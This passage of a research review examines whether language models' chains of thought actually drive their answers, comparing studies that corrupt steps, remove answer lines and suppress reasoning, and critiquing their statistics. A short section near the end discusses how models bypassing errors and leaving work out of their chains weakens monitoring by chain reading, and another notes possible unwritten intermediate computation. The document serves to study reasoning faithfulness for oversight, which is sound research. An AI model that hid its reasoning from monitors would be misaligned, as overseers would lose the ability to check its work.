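Many recent models are trained to write a long chain of reasoning before every reply. Aali and colleagues tested one of them, OpenAI's o3 Mini, on GSM8K. It scored 93.6% when not asked for steps and 92.6% when asked. The model was presumably reasoning in both conditions.

Telling such a model not to reason may not work either. Singh and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B-Instruct with Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a version trained to reason in a separate block before its reply. They told both to write exactly one line containing the answer, and included a command meant to switch thinking off. Across 500 GSM8K questions, the Instruct version wrote an average of 24 tokens and the Thinking version wrote 575. The Thinking version's true average may be higher, because they cut responses off at 1,024 tokens.

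The instruction failed because the software that formats the conversation always opens a thinking block for the Thinking version. Singh and colleagues therefore began the model's response with "Okay, I think I have finished thinking" and the marker that closes the block. Together with the answer-only instruction, this reduced the typical response to about 6 tokens. The model then solved 14% of 50 GSM8K questions, compared with 40% when it reasoned normally.

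Closing the thinking block wasn't enough to get direct answers when the prompt didn't ask for a short answer. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, the model then wrote a median of 1,012 tokens after the block had closed. The reasoning steps had moved into the visible reply. An experimenter who checks only that the thinking block is empty would wrongly record these replies as direct answers.

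This also suggests a fairer comparison for such models, which is to close the thinking block in both conditions and ask for visible steps in only one. Singh and colleagues left the block open in the reasoning condition and closed it in the answer-only condition, so the instruction may not explain the whole difference between their two GSM8K scores. They had a similar problem with a third condition, which had no instruction about reasoning. When they left its block open, their measure of reasoning-like behaviour gave higher scores to single calculations such as 8 × 6 than to GSM8K problems. When they closed it, GSM8K problems scored higher, as expected.

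A six-token answer doesn't show that the model computed nothing else, since DeepSeek V3 worked out intermediate values without writing them in experiments by Brauer and colleagues. A measure developed by Singh and colleagues doesn't establish how often this happens. It compares a model's behaviour without an instruction about reasoning to its behaviour when asked for steps and when asked for only the answer. On GSM8K, both versions of Qwen3-4B behaved more as they did when asked for steps, even after an adjustment for length. But they often wrote visible steps when they had no instruction about reasoning, so the result is little evidence about what a model computes when it gives a six-token answer. Singh and colleagues also say that the measure doesn't prove hidden reasoning.

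Controlling the form of the reasoning is harder still. *THE FIRST FEW TOKENS MATTER* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) reports how well models obeyed eight instructions about their reasoning, such as to write it in Spanish or number every sentence. Average compliance was 7.8% for Qwen3-32B, 2.9% for OLMo-3.1-32B-Think and 50% for GLM-5.2. If one of these models is asked to reason in number words, it may therefore keep using digits, and an unchanged score would then be no evidence that format doesn't matter.

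### Checks for each condition

Since a prompt doesn't guarantee the behaviour it asks for, the experimenter has to check the responses. Yeom and colleagues report these checks for the first 250 GSM8K questions:

| Instruction | Responses with reasoning | Median tokens | Requested format | Answer extracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.0% | 4 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Format only | 96.4% | 277 | 94.3% | 100.0% |
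| Explicit step-by-step | 100.0% | 284 | 98.4% | 100.0% |

A direct response to Leah's problem should not contain the intermediate total, 74, or any equation. A reasoning response should contain at least one step before the answer line. If the model has a separate thinking block, the experimenter has to check both the block and the visible reply. If the provider hides the block, a count of reasoning tokens can at least show whether it was empty.

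**Token count.** The average token count can hide a few very long responses, so the experimenter should also report how many responses reached the output limit. It helps to say which tokens the count includes. Yeom and colleagues give the length of their direct answers as 4 tokens in the table of checks and 7 elsewhere.

The answer line should appear once, at the end, and in the same form under both prompts. If one prompt produces it less often, the experimenter should check whether the missing lines explain part of the accuracy gap.

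A script that extracts answers can find a number in every response and still pick the wrong one, so a 100% extraction rate doesn't show that extraction is accurate. Someone should read a sample of responses from each condition, including some the script marked wrong, and compare the number the script extracted with the answer the model gave.

Dropping responses that fail a check can bias the comparison, as the unfinished six-digit sums show. It is safer to report two accuracies for each condition. The first covers every question and counts unfinished or unreadable responses as wrong. The second covers only the questions where both prompts' responses passed. If one prompt scores higher on the first measure and the other scores higher on the second, the prompts differ in how often they produce a usable response, and the accuracy gap alone can't show whether the steps improved the model's answers.

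## Whether answers follow a wrong number more than a changed format

Comparing prompts with and without steps shows the effect of the whole chain. To find out which part the answer depends on, experimenters alter one step while the model is still solving the problem. If the chain helps through its arithmetic, a wrong number should change the answer, but new wording or layout should not.

### How to alter a chain partway through

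The experimenter alters one step of a chain, deletes everything after it and lets the model continue. The model may carry the wrong value forward (error propagation) or reach the right answer without using it (a bypass). It may also correct the mistake in its text, for example by writing that 32 + 42 is 74, not 76, and then reach the right answer (self-correction).

The experimenter has to delete the steps after the altered one because they contain the original values, which the model could copy. The experimenter also needs a run that continues from the unaltered step, since a model that samples its tokens can change its answer even when nothing was altered. Under greedy decoding, a left-to-right model continuing its own unaltered chain writes the same text again, so any new answer comes from the alteration.

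Lanham and colleagues used this procedure in 2023 with the assistant model from their test of filler tokens. They had another language model write a mistaken version of one sentence in each chain. In the example they print, 30% of a population own a TV, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The altered chain miscopies 24% as 20%. The assistant correctly calculated 20% of 30% as 6%, which wasn't among the choices, so it picked 4.67%, although the correct answer, 7.2%, was slightly closer to 6%.

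Averaged over its position in the chain, a mistake changed roughly half of the answers on AQuA, the set of algebra problems, but only 7% on an easy set of science questions. How closely a model followed its chains was a poor predictor of how much they helped. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, mistakes changed about 31% of answers, although chains raised accuracy by only one point. On HellaSwag, where the model chooses how a passage continues, mistakes changed about 23% of answers, and chains lowered accuracy by almost five points.

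In the same experiments, Lanham and colleagues also tested a format change. They had a model reword the opening steps of each chain without seeing the question, then let the assistant continue. Accuracy stayed close to normal on almost all tasks, which suggests that answers depended more on the content of the steps than on their phrasing. However, the test with mistakes measured how many answers changed, while the rewording test measured accuracy, which can stay level if some answers go from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. Many of the tasks also involved little arithmetic.

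### Wrong sums compared with harmless changes

Aravindan and Kejriwal provide a better comparison, because they scored several kinds of change in the same way on the same 13 models. For each kind, they used 100 GSM8K problems and the opening steps of the published solutions:

- **Wrong sum:** one equation gets a false result, such as 9 × 4 = 15.
- **Changed units:** the quantity stays correct in another unit, so that 160 minutes becomes 9,600 seconds.
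- **Skipped steps:** the chain breaks off early with "Therefore, the answer is:".
- **Extra sentences:** irrelevant remarks appear among the correct steps.
- **Disputed sum:** the correct equation stays, but a new sentence claims that the problem's author thinks the result is something else.

Only the wrong sum replaces a correct value with a false one. Changed units, skipped steps and extra sentences leave the arithmetic correct, while the disputed sum adds a false equation next to the true one. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with unaltered opening steps.

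| Model | Wrong sum | Changed units | Skipped steps | Extra sentences | Disputed sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | −58 | −33 | −15 | −6 | −7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −56 | −11 | 0 | +2 | −7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −35 | −7 | −3 | 0 | −17 |
| Ministral 8B | −29 | −6 | −10 | +3 | −2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −25 | −20 | 0 | −4 | +2 |
| Four open models of 109 to 685 billion parameters, average | −5.5 | −4.8 | −0.3 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
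| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT 5.2, average | −2.3 | −4.0 | 0.0 | +0.5 | −1.0 |
| All 13, average | −18.0 | −8.6 | −2.2 | −0.4 | −2.8 |

The results in the small models match what the arithmetic view predicts. A wrong sum hurt performance far more than any change that left the arithmetic correct. Extra sentences, which change the chain's length and wording but none of its values, had almost no effect.

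The drops are also too large to be chance. Aravindan and Kejriwal don't mark Llama 3.1 8B's fall from 96 to 61 correct answers as statistically significant, but the model saw the same problems under both conditions, so McNemar's test applies. It gives a p-value below one in ten million, no matter how the model's errors in the two conditions overlap. Even GPT 5.2's fall from 99 to 92 gives a p-value of at most 0.04, before correcting for the many models tested.

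In the larger models, wrong sums and changed units reduce accuracy by about the same amount. Even so, some large models take the written values into account by checking them first. In one altered chain, Carmen had $40 − $7 = $89. Gemini 3 Flash called this a typo, recalculated $33 and solved the problem. In another problem, GPT-4o-mini was given 42 + 14 = 54, halved 54 and answered 27 instead of 28.

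The disputed sums help to explain why wrong sums do so much harm. Both show the model a false equation, but the average loss was 2.8 points when the true equation was also present and 18.0 when it wasn't. GPT-4o-mini lost nothing with the true equation present and 25 points without it. The harm therefore seems to come mainly from losing the correct value, rather than from the presence of a wrong one. The comparison isn't exact, because the disputed version also attributes the false result to somebody else, which may make it easier to dismiss.

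Disputing a sum can also cause an error even when the model doesn't use the false number. In a problem about doing five more squats each day, the added sentence said that the author thinks 40 + 5 = 4. Ministral 8B then treated the daily increase as itself growing by five, and answered 60 instead of 45. Someone who checked only whether the answer was wrong would count this as following the false number.

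Two of the other columns are harder to interpret. GPT-4o-mini lost a point on a problem about washing windows because it answered 9,600 seconds when the question asked for minutes. The duration was right, so the mistake was in the form of the answer. As Aravindan and Kejriwal acknowledge, other questions don't specify a unit at all. The skipped-steps version encourages the model to answer immediately but doesn't force it to. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote out the missing steps and got the right answer, while Ministral 3B guessed 17 when the answer was 19.

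Aravindan and Kejriwal also fitted a trend of robustness against model size. They had to guess the closed models' sizes, which they put at 500 billion to 2 trillion parameters. The open models, whose sizes are known, show the same pattern.

### When a format change causes a wrong sum

Changing the format can affect a model's arithmetic, although the comparison between numbers and format assumes it doesn't. *1,729 vs. १७२९* (Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) shows this by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B the same 336 sums with the numbers written in different ways.

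One set of tests changed only the punctuation of the numbers. The table shows how each punctuation style affected the odds of a correct answer, after adjusting for the operation, the number of digits and the prompt. Each figure is the exponential of a regression coefficient.

| Style | Example | Odds relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Commas between thousands, decimal point | 922,436.38 | 1.00 |
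| Thin spaces, decimal point | 922 436.38 | 0.37 |
| Apostrophes, decimal comma | 922'436,38 | 0.28 |
| Indian grouping, decimal point | 9,22,436.38 | 0.26 |
| Thin spaces, decimal comma | 922 436,38 | 0.23 |
| Points between thousands, decimal comma | 922.436,38 | 0.10 |

If a model got 90% of the sums right in the first style, an odds ratio of 0.10 would mean it got about 48% right in the last. But most of the prompts behind these estimates also required the answer in the same style as the question. When Reddy and colleagues accepted an answer in any style, every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro handled the punctuated numbers almost as well as plain ones. Much of the loss therefore came from writing an unfamiliar style rather than reading one.

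In the hardest style, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o failed mainly by giving wrong results rather than by punctuating correct ones badly. But "4.359" in that style means four thousand three hundred and fifty-nine. A model that reads it as a little over four can get the wrong total even if it adds correctly, so some of these "arithmetic errors" may be misreadings. Two solved examples in the prompt raised accuracy by 20 to 60%, which suggests that the models could often do the sums once they had seen the style in use.

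Changing the digits lowered accuracy more. Average accuracy fell by 66 to 87% when the numerals came from another script, such as Devanagari or Thai, and the rest of the prompt was in English. The models could usually read these numerals, since all four converted every Devanagari and Thai number correctly in a separate test. They did much better when the word for the operation was in a language that matched the numerals, and best when the prompt also listed the value of each digit.

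These were isolated sums with numbers of up to eight digits, and no chains. The numbers in GSM8K are mostly smaller and number words are common in English, so writing "thirty-two plus forty-two is seventy-four" should cause less trouble. Still, if accuracy falls after such a change, the model may have needed the chain's original format, or it may have miscalculated later steps because the numbers looked unfamiliar. Testing the model on isolated sums in the new format, and checking the sums it writes after the altered step, would help separate these explanations.

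### Seven ways to make a step wrong

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran the continuation test on a much larger scale. They tested Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model derived from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, on questions from GSM8K, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard.

For Gemma and Llama, they kept only chains with at least three steps and a correct final answer, which left 7,691 of Gemma's 11,390 chains. On GSM8K, they changed either a number or an operator, such as plus to minus. On the other two benchmarks, they used five kinds of false statement in words: confidently asserting a wrong answer, ruling out the right one, reversing a conclusion, drawing a misleading analogy or denying a fact. They made each change a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the chain, and collected 21,238 continuations from Gemma.

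All seven changes make the content of a step wrong. The experiment includes no format changes, so it can show which errors a model follows, but not whether errors affect its answers more than format changes do.

The table shows the share of continuations that ended in a wrong answer, which Jia and Mu count as error propagation. The model's original accuracy is in brackets.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
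|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

Gemma and Llama followed errors more often on benchmarks where their accuracy was lower. The DeepSeek model rarely followed errors, even where its accuracy was low. Jia and Mu attribute this to its training, which they think taught it to check its work. But they altered the steps it writes after its thinking block, when it has usually solved the problem once. If the thinking block was still in the input, the model could have copied the correct values from it.

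Errors near the start of a chain led to more wrong continuations than later ones. Across all of Gemma's tasks, 33.5% of continuations went wrong after an early change, 27.4% after one in the middle and 22.5% after a late one. The number of steps still to write explains part of this. With one or two steps left, 19.7% went wrong, compared with 41.0% with nine or more.

A language model sorted most of the correct answers into bypasses and self-corrections, and the share it classed as bypasses ranged from 4% to 89% across four versions of its prompt. The main difficulty is that a continuation that uses the correct number without comment could count as either. The propagation figures don't have this problem, because an answer only has to be wrong to count. But a model can reach a wrong answer without carrying the altered value forward, as Ministral 8B did when it reinterpreted the squats problem.

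On BIG-Bench Hard, two annotators read 35 continuations that the scoring program had counted as errors and found the correct answer in 14. The program had usually mistaken a stray letter "A" for the model's choice. In a random sample of 25 from this benchmark, the annotators counted 24% as propagation, while the program counted 44%. The order of the three benchmarks stayed the same, but the gaps between them shrank. Whole-number answers don't have this scoring problem.

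### Does difficulty explain nearly everything?

GSM8K was both Gemma's easiest benchmark and the only one with altered numbers in the main experiment, so the low rate there could come from the easy problems or from the kind of change. To separate these explanations, Jia and Mu added false statements in words to GSM8K chains and altered numbers in harder tasks, including the multistep arithmetic part of BIG-Bench Hard, which consists of long expressions with brackets and no story.

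| Change | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| In the numbers or operators | 3.9% of 2,189 | 64.5% of 939 |
| A false statement in words | 6.5% of 5,400 | 18.6% of 612 |

The 3.9% figure combines 2.6% for 1,714 operator swaps and 8.6% for 475 changed numbers. The multistep continuations appear to contain only changed numbers, because a comparison of how large the change was also lists 64.5% beside 8.6%. On that basis, changed numbers propagated about 7.5 times as often on multistep arithmetic as on GSM8K, rather than the 16 times Jia and Mu report. The size of the change made little difference. Adding one to a number led to wrong answers in 6.1% of GSM8K cases and 68.1% of multistep cases, and doubling it and adding three gave similar rates.

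Jia and Mu then combined 28,584 continuations in a logistic regression. If p is the probability of a wrong answer, the model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b·type + c·difficulty + d·type·difficulty.

Type records whether the change was numerical. Difficulty is 1 for GSM8K, 2 for MMLU, 3 for the rest of BIG-Bench Hard and 4 for multistep arithmetic. The interaction term lets the effect of type depend on the task. Jia and Mu added the terms one at a time and measured how much each reduced the deviance, which is minus twice the log-likelihood and measures how badly the predictions fit the outcomes. Type reduced it by 29.4, difficulty by a further 3,567.0 and the interaction by 13.8. Difficulty therefore accounts for 98.8% of the total reduction, type for 0.8% and the interaction for 0.4%.

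The small interaction figure is hard to reconcile with the table above. Altered numbers misled Gemma slightly less often than false statements did on GSM8K, but more than three times as often on multistep arithmetic. Moving from GSM8K to multistep arithmetic multiplied the odds of a wrong answer by about 45 for altered numbers and by 3.3 for false statements.

The regression misses this because of how it sorts the data. The multistep level contains only altered numbers. The 612 false statements on the same task must therefore sit in another level, presumably the rest of BIG-Bench Hard. As a result, the regression never compares 64.5% with 18.6% on the same task, and attributes the high rate to difficulty. Entering the interaction last also leaves it only what type and difficulty haven't already explained. Applying the same procedure to the four cells in the table gives very different shares:

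| Data and order of entry | Type | Difficulty | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and Mu's data, type first | 0.8% | 98.8% | 0.4% |
| Jia and Mu's data, difficulty first | 2.9% | 96.7% | 0.4% |
| Four cells only, type first | about 20% | about 66% | about 14% |
| Four cells only, difficulty first | about 5% | about 80% | about 14% |

Difficulty still matters more, but the kind of change clearly matters too on these tasks. Jia and Mu tried changing the order in which predictors enter the regression and were reassured that the shares changed little. But changing the order can't make up for the crucial comparison missing from the data. The percentages also describe only the deviance that the regression explains. The published rates imply that this is roughly 11% of the total, so most of the variation between continuations has some other source.

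It also isn't clear that multistep arithmetic is the hardest level. Jia and Mu don't report Gemma's accuracy on it. False statements misled Gemma in 18.6% of multistep arithmetic cases, compared with 22.6% for evaluating logical expressions and 24.2% for counting objects, all well below the benchmark's average of 40.9%. By that measure, multistep arithmetic is one of the easier tasks, and it looks exceptionally hard only when the numbers change.

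The pattern is reversed on mathematics questions from MMLU. After false statements, 49.5% of Gemma's continuations went wrong in abstract algebra, 52.2% in college mathematics and 40.7% in formal logic. When Jia and Mu altered numbers in those subjects and in high-school mathematics, the rates were between 7.4% and 18.6%. The subjects were equally hard in both cases. False statements probably did more harm because, on a multiple-choice question, they often name or reject a particular option, whereas an altered number may have little to do with the choice. The most harmful errors seem to be those that replace the value or option the model needs next.

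Better evidence that difficulty matters comes from tests that keep the kind of change the same. Jia and Mu compared 29 MMLU subjects using the same question format and the same five statements, and propagation ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts. They consider this their cleanest result. In related tests by Lanham and colleagues, models added 2 to 16 numbers with and without a chain. The chain changed the answer less often for easier sums and in larger models.

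Part of this relationship may come from keeping only chains that were initially correct. On a hard multiple-choice test, some correct answers are lucky guesses, and almost any disturbance could make them wrong. The selection also excludes questions the model first got wrong, so alterations can only lower accuracy, and any changes from wrong to right are missing from the data. A control that rewords the steps without changing their meaning would show how many correct answers are unstable.

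### Why one model gives two results on GSM8K

Both experiments tested Llama-3.1-8B. When Aravindan and Kejriwal gave it a wrong sum, it failed on at least 35 (36%) of the 96 problems it could solve from correct steps. When Jia and Mu made numerical changes, only 12.4% of its continuations went wrong.

One likely reason is that the studies changed different parts of the equation. Aravindan and Kejriwal always falsified the result, which the next step normally uses. Most of Jia and Mu's changes to Gemma's GSM8K chains were operator swaps, which they describe as changing only the operator. If the result stayed the same, Leah's first step would become "32 − 42 = 74", and the model could still use the correct 74 in the next step. This would explain why so few of the swaps did any harm.

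It is also unclear what the paper's changed numbers looked like. In its printed example, a woman has 5 apples and buys 3 more, but the altered step says she buys 7 more, for a total of 5 + 7 = 12. The sum is correct, so the error is in copying the number from the question. But the paper's standard rule doubles a number and adds three, which would turn 3 into 9. The example therefore seems to be an illustration rather than actual data, and it doesn't show whether the program also updated the total. If it didn't, the step would read "5 + 9 = 8" and still contain the right total.

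The problems differed too. Jia and Mu used only problems that Llama had already solved by itself, and continued from its own chains. Aravindan and Kejriwal used human-written solutions and included problems that the model might not have been able to solve without help. A model should recover from a wrong number more easily if it can solve the problem on its own.

Comparing each wrong answer with the one the altered value should produce would partly settle whether answers follow the wrong number. Jia and Mu instead measured how much of the altered step's new text reappeared later. On GSM8K, 38% of that text reappeared when the answer was wrong, and 27% when the model bypassed the change. The difference is in the expected direction, but it doesn't establish that the new number produced the wrong answer.

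### What a bypass means, and what it implies for monitoring

Gemma bypassed 94.5% of the changes to its GSM8K chains, and Jia and Mu conclude that the chain is largely decorative on such easy tasks. The evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because the model may have worked the answer out again from the question, which stays in the input throughout. Jia and Mu say that forced continuation prevents this, but in their own example of self-correction, the model writes that "the problem says she buys 3, not 7".

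A model that ignores one altered step may still need a chain, because it still has the earlier steps and can write new ones. If it is given "32 + 42 = 76" and writes "74 − 35 = 39", it has ignored the supplied total but still written out the subtraction. In Vera's experiments, models of similar size solved few GSM8K problems without written steps, so Gemma probably relied on some of the text around the altered step. Measuring its question-only accuracy on the same problems would show how much.

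When bypasses are common, a mistake in the chain is weak evidence that the answer is wrong, so someone who monitors a model by reading its chain will raise false alarms. A chain without mistakes may also leave out some of the work behind the answer. The chain is more informative when propagation is common, but the monitor has to catch a wrong step before the model acts on it. Jia and Mu point out that this is hardest on difficult tasks, where monitoring is most needed. Their test applies most directly to errors from outside, such as a wrong figure from a search result or another program, because the model didn't write the altered step. It doesn't show whether a chain that the model writes unaided accurately records how it reached its answer.

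## Whether corruption tests measure arithmetic or the final answer line

A corruption test alters part of a chain of thought and measures how much accuracy falls. A model given a finished chain can copy the answer line, so the result may depend on whether the alteration changes that line.

In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia argues that many corruption tests find where the answer appears in a chain, not which steps the model needs. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its experiments cover open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters.

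### Taking the answer line away

Garcia gave models finished chains with errors at the beginning, in the middle or at the end. He then replaced each stated answer with a neutral sentence and repeated the test. The table shows accuracy in percent. Garcia tested the Qwen models on GSM8K and the DeepSeek model on MATH, a set of competition problems whose solutions normally end with a boxed answer.

| Model | Stated answer | No errors | Errors at the beginning | Errors in the middle | Errors at the end |
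|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | Present | 97.0 | 98.0 | 97.0 | 21.0 |
| Qwen 2.5-3B | Removed | 96.0 | 94.3 | 89.7 | 92.0 |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | Present | 93 | 93 | 93 | 76 |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | Removed | 90 | 90 | 87 | 88 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Present | 69 | 72 | 66 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Removed | 54 | 56 | 39 | 51 |

For Qwen 2.5-3B, errors at the end of the chain caused a 76-point drop when the chain had an answer line and a 4-point drop when it didn't. Without the answer line, errors in the middle did the most damage, causing drops of about 6 points for Qwen 2.5-3B and 15 for the DeepSeek model. The arithmetic view predicts this shift, because a model relies more on the intermediate values when it can't skip to the answer. Someone who tested only chains with an answer line would miss the shift and conclude that nearly all of the benefit comes from the last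 steps and none from the earlier ones.

Garcia describes the change from a 76-point loss to a 4-point loss as a 19-fold collapse. The difference is real, but the ratio is very uncertain because the 95% interval for the smaller loss runs from 0.8 to 7.2 points. The p-value he reports for the collapse, 0.022, tests only whether the 4-point loss differs from zero.

It is also unclear what he altered at the end of a chain that no longer had an answer line. Elsewhere, he explains an unexpected rise in accuracy by saying the corruption disrupted the neutral sentence. If most of the errors fell on that sentence, they left the last equation intact, and we should expect only a small loss.

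Garcia also built 60 problems whose chains never state the answer. The opening steps assign values to symbols, and the later steps refer to those symbols. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, solved 80% of them with an intact chain, 70% with errors at the end and only 3% with errors at the beginning. So the most sensitive position moved from the end of the chain to the beginning. These problems differ from GSM8K in other ways too, but the result shows that a model can depend heavily on the early values in a chain it is given.

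### Correct steps followed by a wrong answer

In his most direct test, Garcia kept every step correct and changed only the answer line. In the problem about Leah, for example, the chain might calculate 39 and then state that the answer is 44. The table shows the model's accuracy with a correct answer line and with a wrong one, how often it repeated the wrong number, and its accuracy when given only the question.

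| Model | Correct line | Wrong line | Gave the wrong number | Question only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 97% | 28% | 63% | 6% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 99% | 0% | 100% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 2% | 98% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 99% | 2% | 98% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 27% | 73% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 52% | 48% | 7.5% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 85% | 39% | 30% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 96% | 94% | 1% | 30% |

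The 7-billion-parameter models almost always gave the stated answer, although the chain had just worked out a different one. The effect weakens in larger models, but more gradually than the table suggests. The 100% for Qwen 2.5-7B comes from a version of the test that stated the wrong answer more forcefully. With the milder wording used for the 32-billion-parameter model, Qwen 2.5-7B gave the wrong number 59% of the time, compared with 6% for the 14-billion-parameter model and 1% for the largest.

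Qwen 2.5-32B could solve 30% of the questions without a chain, which might explain its resistance. Garcia checked the 70 questions that the model couldn't solve alone. The model still answered 93% of them correctly and gave the planted wrong number only once.

This habit doesn't appear to come from instruction tuning, since the version of Qwen 2.5-7B without that training gave the wrong number more often, in 90% of cases. The habit also occurs when the model wrote the reasoning itself. When Garcia added wrong answer lines to 147 correct solutions written by Qwen 2.5-3B, the model followed 69% of them. On 150 common-sense questions with answers in words, it followed 76%, so the habit isn't limited to copying digits.

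The effect of a wrong answer depends heavily on its position. With Qwen 2.5-7B, Garcia moved the wrong answer from the end of the chain to a header before the question. The model then gave that wrong answer in 2% of cases instead of 59%, and its accuracy was 94%. Including a wrong answer somewhere in the prompt was evidently not enough to mislead the model. But the header may not have looked like an answer to the question, and the chain below it presumably still ended with the correct equation.

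### How much the correct steps still contribute

To compare the steps with the answer line, Garcia made each correct or wrong independently, which gives four combinations. Garcia then gave Qwen 2.5-3B 300 chains of each combination.

| | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line | Gain from a correct line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | 100% | 40% | 60 points |
| Wrong steps | 95% | 2% | 93 points |
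| Gain from correct steps | 5 points | 38 points | |

Garcia concludes that the answer text dominates and that correct steps add only 1 to 5 points. Correcting the answer line does have the larger effect, adding about 77 points averaged over the two rows, while correcting the steps adds about 22 on average. But the 1-to-5-point range applies only to chains with a correct answer line, where the model already scores at least 95% and has almost no room to improve. When the line is wrong, correct steps add 38 points. Qwen3-8B shows the same pattern, gaining 1 point from correct steps when the line is correct and 31 when it is wrong.

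The steps and the answer line therefore interact. Before running the experiment, Garcia wrote that if the answer text alone determined the model's output, the two accuracies in the wrong-line column would be roughly equal. They were 40% and 2%, a difference that a model copying only the answer line could not produce.

The 38 points don't prove that the model checked the arithmetic, though. When the steps are correct, the chain for Leah's problem contains the equation 74 − 35 = 39 just before the false answer line. The model might recalculate and answer with its own result, or it might copy the 39 from the equation instead of the 44 from the answer line. When the steps are also wrong, the correct number may not appear anywhere in the chain.

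### The last equation can also give the answer away

Removing a sentence that begins "The answer is" doesn't remove the answer if the equation above it ends in the same number. *The Readout Shortcut* (Liu, 2026) avoids this problem by tracking every appearance of the correct final answer. The experiments used GSM8K questions that each model had solved by itself. The model read a supplied chain of thought and a marker, then had to answer immediately.

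| What the model read | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| No chain | 10.6% | 1.9% |
| Correct steps, cut off before the final answer first appears | 39.9% | 18.3% |
| Correct steps, but a wrong number wherever the final answer appeared | 7.6% | 8.4% |
| Wrong intermediate numbers, correct final answer | 100% | 99.1% |
| The complete, correct chain | 100% | 99.6% |

In Leah's problem, the cut-off chain would give the total of 74 and stop before the subtraction. About three quarters of the questions needed only one more operation after the cut-off. The incomplete steps helped both models, so they contained usable information. But most of that benefit disappeared when a wrong number stood where the answer should be. The models gave that number about 92% of the time, even when one subtraction or multiplication would have produced the right answer.

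These results suggest that the high accuracy in Garcia's chains without an answer line came largely from the last equation. His 3-billion-parameter Qwen model still solved 96% of problems without the line, whereas Liu's smaller one solved 40% without the answer itself. The models and questions differ, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

Liu also tested how the wording around a number affects copying by adding a wrong number after a correct solution, just before the marker. The two models gave that number in 88 to 89% of cases when it followed "the answer is", in 26 to 45% when it stood alone, and in 21 to 34% when it followed "Note:". The number and its position stayed the same. The format therefore affects which number a model takes from a finished chain, but this is a much narrower claim than saying that writing a chain helps because of its format.

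The two studies' results differ for larger models. When Liu put a wrong number at the end, Qwen 2.5-7B gave it in only 9.5% of cases, while Garcia reports 59% or 100% for the same model. Liu left the correct answer step in the chain and added the wrong number after it, whereas Garcia replaced the correct answer line, which may make the wrong answer harder to reject. The instructions also differed, and the wording of the line strongly affected the result in Garcia's own experiments. Liu's experiments independently support the idea that small models copy answers from finished chains, but not Garcia's claim that the effect is almost total at 7 billion parameters. No one appears to have published a direct replication of Garcia's experiments.

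### Computing while writing and copying while reading

A model that copies answers from finished chains might also reach its answer early and write remaining steps that don't affect it. Garcia tested this by having two models write their own chains for 200 GSM8K questions and stopping them after each step to ask for an immediate final answer. In a third test, he supplied correct chains one step at a time.

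| Chain | Question only | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by Qwen 2.5-3B | 1.5% | 2% | 14% | 27% | 24% | 56% |
| Written by Qwen 2.5-7B | 1.5% | 2% | 8% | 14% | 16% | 49% |
| Correct, supplied in stages | 2% | 5% | 27% | 53% | 77% | 99% |

After the first step, each model could answer only about four of the questions it eventually got right (3.5% for the smaller model and 4.1% for the larger one, with 95% intervals that extend to about 9% and 10%). The models evidently needed most of their steps before they could state the answer. Kudo and colleagues found similar evidence with internal probes, which could read each value only around the time the model wrote it.

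The final accuracies of 56% and 49% are suspiciously low. Liu measured 89% for Qwen 2.5-7B on GSM8K and 67% for a version with 1.5 billion parameters. Unfinished responses or faulty answer extraction may have substantially lowered the measured accuracy of Garcia's models. This probably doesn't explain why accuracy rises with each step, but it makes the exact percentages less reliable.

These results are compatible with copying because a model can depend on its arithmetic when writing a chain, yet copy the answer from a finished chain without using the arithmetic in it. While the model is writing, there is no answer to copy yet, so it has to produce 74 and then 39. A finished chain already contains the answer, and in ordinary text the number after "the answer is" nearly always agrees with the working, so copying that number usually succeeds. The model also copies at the end of its own solutions,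 when it calculates 39 in the last equation and repeats it in the answer line.

For the same reason, one of Liu's findings is weaker evidence than it seems. When the models wrote freely, their final answer matched the last number in their chain 96 to 97% of the time, and over 90% of the time when the answer was wrong. Liu interprets the match on wrong answers as a sign of copying instead of calculation, but a model that miscalculates 74 − 35 as 41 and then reports 41 would produce the same match.

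Reasoning models can settle on an answer well before they stop writing. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) examined chains from gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, and located a point in each where the text so far already led to the model's final answer. Corrupting the chain up to that point changed the answer far more often than corrupting the text after it. In the later text, the model often seemed to question or recheck its answer, with little or no effect on the result. The researchers asked for an answer directly after the corrupted text, so the model couldn't rely on an untouched answer line further down. The earlier text may still have stated the answer, though, so the result doesn't show that the model recalculated it.

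### Sign errors and unstable scores

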